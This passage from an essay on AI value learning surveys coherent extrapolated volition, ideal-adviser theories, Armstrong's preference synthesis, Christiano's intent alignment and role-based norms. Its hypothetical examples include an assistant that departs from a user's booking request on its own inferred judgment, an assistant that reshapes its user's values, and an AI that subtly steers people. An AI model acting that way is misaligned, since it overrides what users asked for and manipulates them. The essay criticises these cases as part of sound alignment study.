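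Yudkowsky designed the procedure for humankind, to decide what a superintelligence should do. The superintelligence would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the procedure as a goal for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. It wasn't meant for everyday tasks such as booking holidays, but extrapolating humankind's wishes probably means extrapolating each individual's wishes first. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on LessWrong, calls that step "personal CEV".

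In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky described the basic operation. The AI accurately models how the person makes decisions, separates the values in the model from the beliefs, replaces the person's beliefs with the AI's better ones, and runs the model again. The first run predicts that the person drinks the bleach, and the second has them ask for water. In the toy model of parts, this corrects the shared world model and leaves the aggregation unchanged. More thinking might change the aggregation too. It might only add options to the person's usual majority vote, which led to the solo retreat, but if the dynamic allows enough thinking, the person might also notice that majority voting serves them badly and drop it.

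### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and admitted that they were ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the person would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were.

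| Distance | What the present person would make of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | It is their actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | They would readily agree once they heard the explanation | Fred wants box B |
| Medium | They would need long education and argument, and then find it obvious | Fred doesn't want Steve dead |
| Long | They would find it incomprehensible | Fred's remote future self prizes cheesecake, for reasons he cannot follow |

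An AI should do less as these quantities grow, and they should weaken instructions to do something much faster than instructions not to do something. If there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. When spread and muddle get too high, a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

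Distance measures how hard a conclusion would be to explain to the person, not whether they would reject it. Yudkowsky says that a long-distance volition would baffle the present person rather than outrage them. But some conclusions are easy to explain and still unwelcome. The user in the holiday story would immediately understand "you want to leave your partner", but might deny it for the rest of their life.

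Yudkowsky thought that between humans, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because a friend's guesses about what Fred would want are too unreliable and people are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. He did not extend this rule to a superintelligent genie. If the genie warns Fred that a wish is dangerous and then grants it because Fred insists, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and shooting him. A present-day assistant knows more facts than a friend, but nobody has shown that its guesses about a user's deeper wishes are reliable, so the rule for friends seems to fit it better.

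### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had already developed the same idea for another purpose, to define what is good for a person. Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he could foresee all the consequences of his options. Richard Brandt, in 1979, counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully informed and reasoned without mistakes.

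Railton defines a person's good in terms of what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. The second "want" is needed because the informed version may have no desire to do what the actual person should do. For example, someone who plans to see a film should look up when it starts. The fully informed version already knows, and so has no desire to look it up, but would still advise the actual person to do so. Because the informed version serves as an adviser, these accounts are called ideal-adviser theories.

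Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is "unworkable". An adviser has to compare all the lives a person could lead, but some lives can only be judged by living them, and living one can bias how a person experiences another. A cloistered monk's life feels different to someone who remembers twenty years as a bond trader. Sobel doubted that it would help for the adviser to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Someone who remembers every life looks back on the monk's from a point of view that the monk never had and may misjudge it, and the process might also drive them mad.

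He had two further objections. The first is that a person changes over time, so there are many possible advisers, and they may disagree. The second is that an adviser accustomed to perfection might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

The first of these difficulties can arise in an ordinary choice, without amnesia. In an example from *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, if a person marries, they will develop exacting standards for marriage and decide that their own falls short. If they stay single, their standards will be laxer and they will wish they had married. They could know in advance that they will prefer the life they didn't choose and still not know which life is better for them, because their standards depend on which one they choose.

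*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives two replies. The first is that an AI needs only a decent estimate of a person's good, whereas a definition of it must be right in every case. The second is a parliament, in which the AI simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade. No single adviser has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and voting and trading give the many voices a way to reach a decision. The essay concedes that no member could compare their own life with all the others, that most members might be insane if they were chosen at random, and that the parliament may still judge that the actual person would be better off dead.

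A commenter asked why a parliament should settle comparisons within one person when people don't accept it as a solution for comparisons between people. The question is fair, because the parliament needs voting rules and seat numbers, which are themselves weights. Another commenter pointed out that the simulated selves might act in their own interests, for example by debating for as long as possible to keep existing.

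Yudkowsky replied in the same comments by dropping the idea that the adviser should judge each life from the inside. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin a wonderful idea, he wrote, and that is no reason to give him any. The adviser should judge future experiences by the person's current values, including their concern for their future selves, without taking on the desires those selves would have. He also thought the adviser would not recommend death if it valued outcomes directly, instead of as losses from its own exalted position, and accurately modeled how the ordinary person would feel. It would then recognize that small improvements would bring that person great joy. These replies seem to work, but they make the proposal more modest, because the target is now what the person already values, with better information.

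Defenders can also accept that some lives can't be ranked against each other. If half of the well-informed advisers recommend marriage and half recommend staying single, perhaps neither life is better, and the person may choose either. A commenter on *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum discussion of Sobel's paper, suggested studying why people's desires change as they learn more. If the reasons are familiar ones such as fun, intimacy and autonomy, an adviser could use those directly instead of simulating better-informed versions of the person.

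The philosopher Connie Rosati asked why the adviser's opinion should count at all. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she held that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. The adviser has the information but may have become a different person in acquiring it. She also argued that these accounts identify a person with their current motives, although people have ideals that conflict with those motives and want to ask what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997) replied that personal ideals can count among the motives. This works for ideals the person already has, like Fred's wish to be free of hatred, but it gives no authority to ideals the adviser acquires while becoming informed.

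### Building a utility function from the present person

Stuart Armstrong, who works on how an AI could learn human values, proposed a method that combines a person's current preferences into one utility function. The method has five main steps and needs no adviser. Armstrong did not mean the result to be a philosophical ideal, and a selfish person will get a selfish function.

1. The AI collects *partial preferences*. Each one compares two situations that differ in a single respect, such as being rich or poor, within the person's own mental picture of the world. The AI also records how strong the preference is.
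2. It fills the gaps by asking, or by predicting the answers to, brief hypothetical questions. Long or leading questions could create preferences that weren't there before. Answers about extreme situations count for less, because people's concepts may break down there.
3. It groups similar preferences and extends them to new cases. A wish to avoid one dark alley might become a dislike of violence and theft everywhere.
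4. It puts the results on a common scale and adds them up according to their weights.
5. It applies *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. These raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Some are about the method itself, such as a philosopher's wish to give simple principles extra weight.

The method also removes the effects of false beliefs. Armstrong's example is someone who wants to date a particular person because they think it would make them happy and respected. The AI keeps the wishes for happiness and respect, and if the belief is wrong, it steers them away from the relationship. The assistant in the holiday story did something similar, so an AI that stays close to someone's present preferences can still interfere in their relationships.

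The invented holiday example illustrates the fifth step. With equal weights, the solo retreat narrowly won. Suppose the person also wants to be someone who puts people before money, strongly enough to double Company's weight and halve Thrift's. The lake house then wins with 7 + 3 + 14 = 24, ahead of the seaside (20.5), the city break (19.5) and the solo retreat (17). The person's own ideal has changed the weights, which is better than having a designer pick them, but the AI still had to estimate how much to change them.

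Even strong ideals should not always override a person's other preferences. In an earlier model, *Learning (meta-)preferences*, higher-order preferences always overrode lower ones. The post shows the problem with two dessert examples. In an old joke, Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Most people would rather not choose like that, so they have a meta-preference that an extra option they don't take should not affect their choice. But someone who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, since removing the largest slice would change their choice. The earlier model needed a third level of preference to allow for this politeness. The later version weighs the levels against each other, so a vague wish to meet some standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular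 person.

One reader objected to the third step. Someone may value positive conscious experience, but to extend that preference to every possible case, an AI would need to know which physical systems are conscious, and philosophers don't know how to tell. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning could not solve this. He considered it part of a separate problem, working out what the person's concepts refer to, but it still has to be solved before the sum means much.

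### Several places to stop

Kulveit raised a different problem with Armstrong. A person who is asked a suitable series of questions about their meta-preferences may conclude that an AI should follow their explicit reasoning and the axioms of rational choice. If asked other questions, the same person may want it to follow their heart, including love, joy and many motives they never put into words. Each conclusion is stable because a person who reaches it will also approve of how they reached it. Whoever chooses the questions could therefore determine what the person concludes.

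In the holiday example, the result can depend on the order of the assistant's questions. If the assistant first asks whether the person wants to put people before money, they say yes, and the lake house wins as before. When it later asks whether guilt has too much influence on their decisions, they answer that this is love, not guilt. If the assistant asks about guilt first, the person agrees that it has too much influence, decides that half of their wish for company was guilt, and halves Company's weight. The later question about people and money then sounds to them like more guilt, so they dismiss it, and the solo retreat wins by 20.5 to 16.5. In both cases the person has thought carefully and does not regret the result.

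Armstrong replied that there were almost certainly several such end points, which was why he wanted every meta-preference to keep at least some weight. If the two sets of weights in the example count equally, the lake house averages 20.25 and the solo retreat 18.75. No single line of questioning then fully determines the result. But the lake house wins only if the first set gets more than four elevenths of the total, and below that the solo retreat wins. Armstrong's answer reduces the influence of the order of questions, but it adds a higher-level set of weights that also has to be justified.

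A forum explainer, also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that where there are multiple attractors, meaning several conclusions that reflection could settle on, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". That is sensible for the future of humankind, which can be left undecided for a while. A person who wants a hotel by Friday cannot wait as long, but the assistant can describe each line of thought and let them choose. *On the limits of idealized values* reaches a similar conclusion. Ways to idealise a person include giving them all the facts, removing their biases and letting their different perspectives negotiate, and the essay tells the reader that the choice among them is "on you".

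### Aspirations instead of expressed preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI to follow people's aspirations without simulating anyone's reflection. They point to a gap between what people say they want from an AI and what they reward. Users say honesty matters a great deal to them, but in the moment they rate agreement above correction, and developers who train on those ratings end up with models that flatter. Similar gaps appear in other choices, such as when people scroll late into the night and regret it.

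The proposed remedy is a fixed minimum standard. An AI should aim for competence, meaning that its advice works when judged by results, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, it can adapt to different values. The argument is about whole populations, but it matters for individual requests because the user's own goal determines which results count. Aiming for competence therefore doesn't justify replacing that goal with a better one.

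Kazeev and Phan object that CEV makes everything depend on what people would want. If an AI concluded that people would, on reflection, approve of being deceived for their own good, it would deceive them. They think an AI that aims only at good results would also learn to deceive people, since patients with inflated confidence in a treatment are more likely to stick to it. So honesty has to be a limit that good results cannot override. That limit would have stopped the holiday assistant, but not an assistant that openly refused to book anything until the couple had talked.

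What people say does differ from what they do, but this doesn't prove that their words reflect what they want. A person may state an aspiration because it is the respectable answer, and in the model of parts an aspiration comes from the same imperfect aggregation as a request. The case for a floor is stronger when it rests on the usefulness of accurate information, which helps with almost any goal, so a person has reason to want it whichever of their parts the request reflects.

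### Would have agreed, and did agree

An AI that correctly predicts a person would endorse an outcome on reflection may still lack their permission to bring it about. Ronald Dworkin raised this problem for John Rawls's theory of justice, which appeals to the principles people would agree to in an imaginary fair situation. Dworkin asked why an agreement that nobody made should bind anyone. If there are good reasons to accept the principles, those reasons justify them without the imaginary agreement.

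The same is true of Fred. His helper has an excellent reason to give him box B, because he wants the diamond and the diamond is in it. Fred has consented only to box A, but if the helper tells him where the diamond is, he will ask for box B a few seconds later. When so little separates a person's request from what they would want on reflection, actual consent is usually this easy to get, and there is little excuse for relying on hypothetical consent. Hypothetical consent is more useful when nobody can reach the person, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient, or when the last cheap room will go before the traveller wakes up.

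At medium distance, the person would really agree only after a long course of education and argument from the AI. They might then agree because they had seen the truth, or because the course had changed them. Armstrong noted that people tend to say no when a machine tells them what they really prefer, so he suggested involving them in building the utility function. He also suggested that, if the function seemed safe enough, the AI might subtly steer them towards it. A reader replied that anyone who found out would trust the AI less. Even if nobody found out, people steered into agreement would agree sincerely, so their agreement would no longer be evidence that the function was right. At long distance, the person cannot understand the explanation and so cannot consent. Hypothetical endorsement therefore has less authority as the promised improvements get larger.

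People can, however, give actual consent to a procedure. Someone might tell an assistant to book whichever hotel they would choose if they had read all the reviews. That permits a short extrapolation about hotels, but not conclusions about the person's relationship. Yudkowsky's dynamic includes a similar step, which checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before working out what follows from it. But the dynamic checks this using a model of Fred. Someone eventually has to ask Fred himself, and his answer covers only what he can foresee.

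Actual consent has its own weakness, because Fred did ask for box A. If his helper knows that the box is empty, the request doesn't excuse staying silent, and the prediction that Fred would object is a good reason to stop and tell him. A prediction that he would approve is a much weaker reason to go ahead without telling him, since telling him would take so little effort. Fred may also order his helper to stop arguing and hand over the box. That is also an actual decision, about the kind of help he wants, and when he would lose only a diamond, the helper can give him box A.

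## The case for following the request or the rules of the role

Some people think an assistant should treat requests in general the way Fred's helper can treat his order to hand over box A. In their view, a person who asks for something has already settled the conflict behind the request, well or badly, and the assistant should start from that decision. It should consider the request's purpose, to avoid granting it as literally as Midas's wish was granted, but it shouldn't ask what the person should have wanted. Other critics of recombination think preferences are too thin and changeable to be worth collecting, and that an assistant should answer to standards suited to its job.

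Following the request makes the result easier to check. Someone who asked for a week at the seaside can look at the booking and cancel it if it is wrong, but they can't check a claim that Quiet, Thrift and Company would have struck a different bargain, because the bargaining happened inside the assistant's model of them. Following the request also means the assistant claims less authority. People who ask a travel agent for a hotel have not asked the agent to judge which of their motives deserve more weight, and the agent can book the hotel without doing so.

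### Trying to do what someone wants

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential definition of this aim in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He wrote that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This is usually called intent alignment, and Christiano defined it in nearly the same words on the podcast AXRP (2021).

The definition concerns the assistant's motives and leaves out its knowledge and skill. Suppose an assistant buys apples for someone because it thinks they like them, but the person prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get what the person wanted. Learning that the person prefers oranges would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant also has to decide when to ask, by weighing how much the choice matters to the person, how confident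 it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be, and it can misjudge this too.

This definition protects requests less than it first appears to. The assistant in the holiday story sincerely believed that the user wanted to break up. If "what the person wants" covers everything they want, the assistant was trying to provide it, so it was aligned but badly mistaken. Christiano admitted that this phrase is even more problematic than "trying", and he treated clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. The definition rules out the horrible hotel only if we give full weight to its last words, what the person wants *it to do*. Someone may want to leave their partner and still not want a booking assistant to arrange it. People want many things they would rather do themselves, put off, or never act on, and a procedure that collects what each part of a person wants can easily miss this.

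### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Christiano's earlier Arbital essay, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, describes two ends of a spectrum. An ambitious learner works out a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes, well enough to go on pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. It might spend months or years on goals the person would never have set, because it thinks they serve what the person really wants. A narrow learner picks up the goals someone is pursuing now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct errors, but only those the person could recognise as errors.

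Telling Fred where the diamond is and then giving him box B would be a narrow correction. So would telling the seaside traveller about the lake house, since they would probably see at once that it was better. Booking the lake house without telling them is harder to justify on this view, because they can't recognise an improvement they haven't heard about.

Christiano was cautious about the ambitious approach partly because he doubted that its target exists. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions about how to balance their own welfare against other people's, or about which activities they want to pursue and which they only enjoy in the moment. He thought that in many of these cases a unified "what I want" is unlikely to exist, and if it doesn't, an ambitious learner would have to supply one.

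He also saw the main weakness of the narrow approach. A clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want to use those plans. That requires more than correcting obvious slips. He answered that narrow goals can be large. Someone may want to stay in control of their AI systems, gain resources, or better understand what they want, and a narrow learner could pursue any of these goals with all its ingenuity while still asking questions. People with capable assistants might also make much better long-term plans themselves.

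Another of Christiano's suggestions makes the boundary less clear. A narrow learner could help a person deliberate by removing the errors that get in the way of their immediate aims, and the conclusions could then define their values. He allows this deliberation to be hypothetical, so a system that began by handling appointments could end up simulating the person's reflection, with all the difficulties that Yudkowsky's proposal met.

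*What is narrow value learning?* uses the term differently, to mean learning to behave as people want within a limited domain, without expecting the behaviour to carry over to unfamiliar situations. That limit would keep a travel assistant out of people's relationships, but it might not stop the assistant from choosing the solo retreat, since a retreat is still a holiday. Christiano's version would prevent that choice, because going away with their partner is one of the things the person is trying to do.

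### The request to be more productive

The main objection to following requests comes from Kulveit and Hadshar's example of a productivity assistant, which does what its user asked by making the user stop caring about anything except work.

*The self-unalignment problem* connects this example to a more general worry. A capable system that learns to produce what someone approves of will also learn, at least implicitly, how that person's parts combine to produce the approval. It can then win more approval by doing better work or by making the person easier to please. If Thrift complains about the cost after every holiday, the assistant could look harder for cheap hotels, but it might be easier to get the person to stop caring about money.

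A similar incentive can arise in a system designed only to carry out instructions, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out. Let R(s, c) be the reward the system gets in state s when the current context, such as the user's latest instruction, is c. Users can change c whenever they like, which seems to leave them in charge. But a system that keeps working from one instruction to the next will try to maximise the total:

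U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T).

This total depends on which instructions the user gives. If easy requests earn 10 each and hard ones earn 4, five easy requests earn 50 and five hard ones earn 20, so the system can increase the total by persuading the user to ask for easy things.

Their remedy is a system with deliberately incomplete preferences. It prefers one course of events to another only if the user gives the same instructions at the same times in both, so it has no reliable tendency to push the user towards a particular series of instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that it remains unclear how to build this at scale. Even if someone did, it would not protect the productivity user. The system would have no reason to change what the user asks for, but it could still change the user to deliver what they had already asked for.

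Interpreting the request by its purpose is a better defence. If an assistant knows its user doesn't want to lose their friends and goes ahead anyway, it is not trying to do what the user wants it to do, so it is misaligned by Christiano's definition. The example is therefore a strong objection to literal obedience but a much weaker one to intent alignment.

But an assistant can't work out the purpose of a request without knowing something about the user's other preferences, which the request left out. For example, it has to know that the user cares about their friends to see that ending those friendships would be a terrible way to free up an evening.

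The other parts of the user's preferences have less power here than in recombination, however. When an assistant recombines preferences, each part helps decide the goal, and the assistant might conclude that the user should work less. When it reads a request for its purpose, it keeps the user's goal, and the other parts only restrict how it may pursue that goal. A user who asks for help planning a working Saturday will see less of their friends, but the assistant helps anyway because the user knows this and has accepted it. Making the user indifferent to their friends is different because it changes the person who decides what to accept. An assistant can follow this rule without weighting the parts or putting them on a common scale. It needs only a rough idea of what the user would object to.

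However, each purpose behind a request may have another purpose behind it. The user may want to be productive to get a promotion, and want the promotion to impress their father, and an assistant that pursues that last purpose has taken on the role of a therapist. Christiano's limit on corrections helps because the person must be able to recognise the error as theirs. Beyond that point, the assistant can ask. The user can answer "Do you want to work longer, or get more done in the same hours?" in a few seconds, and this would settle more than simulating years of their inner dialogue.

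### The reasons behind a ranking

Both sides so far disagree about who should combine people's preferences, but they both assume that people have preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question that assumption. A preference, as economists and AI researchers use the term, is just a ranking of two options without the reasons behind it, so it is a poor guide to what someone would want when circumstances change.

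In the holiday example, a promise to visit a friend became a fourth part of the person's preferences. The seaside scored 8 on this part and the lake scored 2 only because the friend lives by the sea. If the friend moves to the lake, the scores should swap, and if the friend releases the person from the promise, this part should be removed. A system that stored only the scores would keep recommending the seaside.

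Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. First, the person evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as whether each would be kind, healthy, or fair to someone else. Then they weigh these judgments against each other, in a way that depends on the context and may leave some options unranked. Finally, they choose. This looks similar to the toy model of parts and an aggregation mechanism, and a defender of recombination could reasonably accept it as a refinement of that model. The important differences are that each standard has content a system could reason about, and that the weighing may not produce an answer.

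The assumption that a person can rank any two options fails when the options are good or bad in such different ways that neither is better and they are not equally good. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An AI that must rank everything will rank these too, and may then steer the person towards a life they had not yet decided to prefer. Harsanyi's theorem, in its original form, doesn't apply to such a person, because it assumes that every part can compare any two prospects. The person isn't irrational, because like Wentworth's pizza committee, they can avoid exploitation despite the gaps in their preferences, by never accepting something worse than an option they have already turned down.

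Proponents of the argument accept that it has limits. People are usually willing to trade one value against another in ordinary choices, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give travel planning and buying groceries as examples. A single score for holidays may therefore be adequate for choosing between hotels. Problems arise when an assistant uses the same score to decide whether the user should bring their partner, or stay in the relationship.

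Richer descriptions of what people care about might help. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values support one another. The paper notes that a preference ranking can show that someone puts career before relationships, but not whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people. The productivity request is ambiguous in the same way.

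One approach they describe counts something as a value only if the person treats it as part of living well, not merely as a means. "Acquiring wealth" fails this test, and "Thrift" seems to fail it too. The assistant would have to ask what the savings were for. If they were for a child's education, the difference between two hotels might hardly matter. If the person takes pride in living cheaply, the test would exclude something they care about unless the interviewer noticed.

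Thick models also offer a way to settle conflicts between values without assigning them weights. Someone torn between honesty and tact may find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person they are talking to, that explains when each should come first. Similarly, a traveller torn between rest and company might realise that they wanted unhurried time with their partner, and choose the lake house. Such a value may not exist for every conflict.

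Edelman and colleagues describe the most developed example, a method for groups called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about what they would attend to in a difficult choice. One question was how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted it to tell her not to, as the Bible says. On reflection, they focused on whether she would have chances to consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value over another in that situation, and the researchers built a graph from these judgments to find the highest-ranked values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

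That is good evidence that people can accept such a procedure for a public question, but weaker evidence that the interviews found what people valued. An interviewer that turns "don't do it" into a wish for mentors may have uncovered the reason behind the instruction, or may have replaced the instruction with something milder that nobody objects to. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, and they list how to tell moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

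### Preferences that take shape in the asking

Kanwal and Tran make a more radical objection in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that preferences come in layers, keep changing, and take shape through interaction, including with the system trying to learn them. Recombination assumes instead that a person's parts are already there for an AI to find.

Some researchers distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Someone might want another drink, plan to get up early for training, think of themselves as a runner and value health, all at once. This distinction doesn't determine which layer an assistant should obey. Hunger, scarcity and age change what people want, and so does choosing, since people often come to like an option more after they pick it.

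Asking about preferences can also affect them. People favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results as survival rates than as death rates, although the numbers are equivalent. They also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention. On this view, the scores for Quiet, Thrift and Company might not exist until an assistant asks for them, and a differently worded question would have produced different scores.

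The research they cite supports this more strongly for some preferences than for others. Choosing an option changes later preferences mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain, and broad values such as security and benevolence are fairly persistent. A person's attachment to their partner may well exist before anyone asks about it, but a preference precise enough to rate a particular hotel 7 rather than 6 probably doesn't. The lake house's whole advantage for Quiet, Thrift and Company comes from such one-point differences.

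Since an AI can't avoid influencing what people want, Kanwal and Tran would have it improve people's well-being under limits on how it may change them. One limit concerns conflict between the layers. If Dₜ measures how much the layers disagree at time t, the total disagreement must stay below some tolerance ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε.

The number γ, which is at most 1, lets later conflicts count for less. A second limit requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with how things went, judging by the preferences they have at the end.

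The productivity assistant could pass both tests. Suppose that work and friendship conflict at a level of 0.5 each week for ten weeks, with γ equal to 1 and a tolerance of 3. Leaving the user alone gives a total of 5, which exceeds the tolerance. Making the user stop caring about friends after two weeks reduces the total to 1. At the end, the user has no complaint because they no longer care about friends. Kanwal and Tran also call for limits on manipulation, and in this case those limits alone would have to prevent the assistant from changing the user this way.

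A stricter test from Carroll and colleagues, which *Constructive Alignment* also discusses, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. The test would probably reject the productivity assistant, because the user's original preferences would count against it. But doing nothing always passes, and in realistic situations it would often be the recommendation. Vetoes have the same problem, but it is worse here because preferences the person doesn't yet have can also block a change.

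### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should meet the standards of its role, because preferences that change, conflict and are sometimes incomplete can't determine what it should do. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone prefers, or that their preferences in one setting apply in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help someone harm others.

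They argue that developers already work this way, whatever they call it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model on those judgments. The raters usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. They are assessing how well the model does a job, which may differ from what they would enjoy as users. This is a fair description of the raters' instructions, but Kazeev and Phan's complaint that people reward flattery suggests that personal liking also affects the ratings.

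Role norms don't always favour the request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant recognises that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. Such an assistant would protect the productivity user's friendships because the user values them, whereas an assistant that reads the request for its purpose would protect them because the user never asked to lose them. The two approaches differ if the user says, "I know I'll lose touch with my friends, and I want to." Reading for purpose then favours helping, while role norms support both helping and holding back, because the assistant should respect the person's autonomy and also the values that the request seems to sacrifice.

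Recombiners can use this point. Norms conflict just as motives do, so an assistant needs a rule for settling the conflicts, and somebody has to choose the rule. In a simple case from Edelman and colleagues, a student asks an AI instructed to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers. Edelman and colleagues use the case to criticise values written as plain text, but a longer list of norms would only add more possible conflicts.

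The people who write the norms have mixed motives too. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine that Microsoft gave Sydney three instructions: to avoid illegal or offensive behaviour, to help the user, and to be engaging. These can conflict, and they may come from different parts of the company, one that craves attention, another that fears bad publicity and another that cares about shareholder value. The rules of a role are then the result of someone else combining their own competing motives, so they have the same flaws as a request and less connection to the user.

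Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the people affected should negotiate the norms for each kind of system. They expect this to be far easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. Where people haven't agreed, an AI could simulate a bargain and follow the norms they would have agreed to. This is the procedure the recombiner wanted, now run between people, and Dworkin's objection to imaginary agreements applies to it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that when a system has little effect on others, each person can have one that serves their own goals. A week at the seaside is close to such a case, and there the decision returns to a person whose goals conflict.

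Users can check a rule more easily than a set of weights, even if a stranger chose both. A rule such as "tell the user before departing from the request" is the same for everyone, so users can read it, argue about it and notice when an assistant breaks it. The weights in a simulated bargain differ from person to person, and the user has no independent way to check them. But a rule made for everyone will suit some people badly, such as a user who wants an assistant to talk them out of working every weekend. That user can ask for this in advance, which makes the assistant's objections part of the request.

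## Can the parts of a person's preferences be learned?

To recombine the parts of a person's preferences, an assistant needs something like the table of scores for Quiet, Thrift and Company. Users don't provide such a table, so the assistant has to fill it in from what the person does and says. If it suggests the lake house and the person still wants the seaside, the assistant may have missed a part, such as the promise to a friend who lives by the sea, or the person may be making a mistake. The assistant should drop the suggestion if it missed a part and explain it better if the person is mistaken, but the choice alone doesn't show which is true.

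### Behaviour fits too many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed how general this problem is. The paper models a person as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

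For someone who picks the seaside over the lake, two possible pairs are:

- Seaside 1, lake 0, and the person picks the option with the higher score.
- Seaside 0, lake 1, and the person picks the option with the lower score.

Both pairs predict the same choice. The second describes someone who reliably acts against their own wishes. No observation of their choices could refute that description, absurd as it sounds, because reversing both the rewards and the planner never changes the behaviour. In fact, every possible reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the same behaviour regardless. More data wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

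When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. Some of the simplest pairs are useless. One describes a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another describes a perfectly rational person whose only wish, in any situation, is to do what they do. A programmer could build either by adding a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour.

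Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a believable account of the person takes longer to write down, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. One of their supporting examples is that seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They do prove the results about reversed and useless pairs, assuming a reasonable programming language.

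This ambiguity matters because an assistant acts on a person's preferences. Both descriptions of the seaside traveller predict the same booking, but a helpful assistant would send the traveller to the seaside on one description and to the lake on the other. The same kind of ambiguity would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that builds on the result, points out that it makes no practical difference which of two theories we use if they always make the same predictions.

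One possible solution is to examine how the person makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could read Alice's decision procedure, we would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it has her call when those chances are good or bad. But we would need to know what each step in the procedure represents, and nobody has labelled the steps in a human brain.

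People judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they can't have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. An assistant needs such assumptions too. Choosing them is hard because judgments of rationality differ between cultures, and a person may change their mind after hearing an argument or when the questions come in a different order.

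### Any choices fit enough selves

Dividing the person into parts makes the problem harder, because the observer must find several sets of preferences and the rule that combines them. Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades and usually call the parts "selves" or "rationales".

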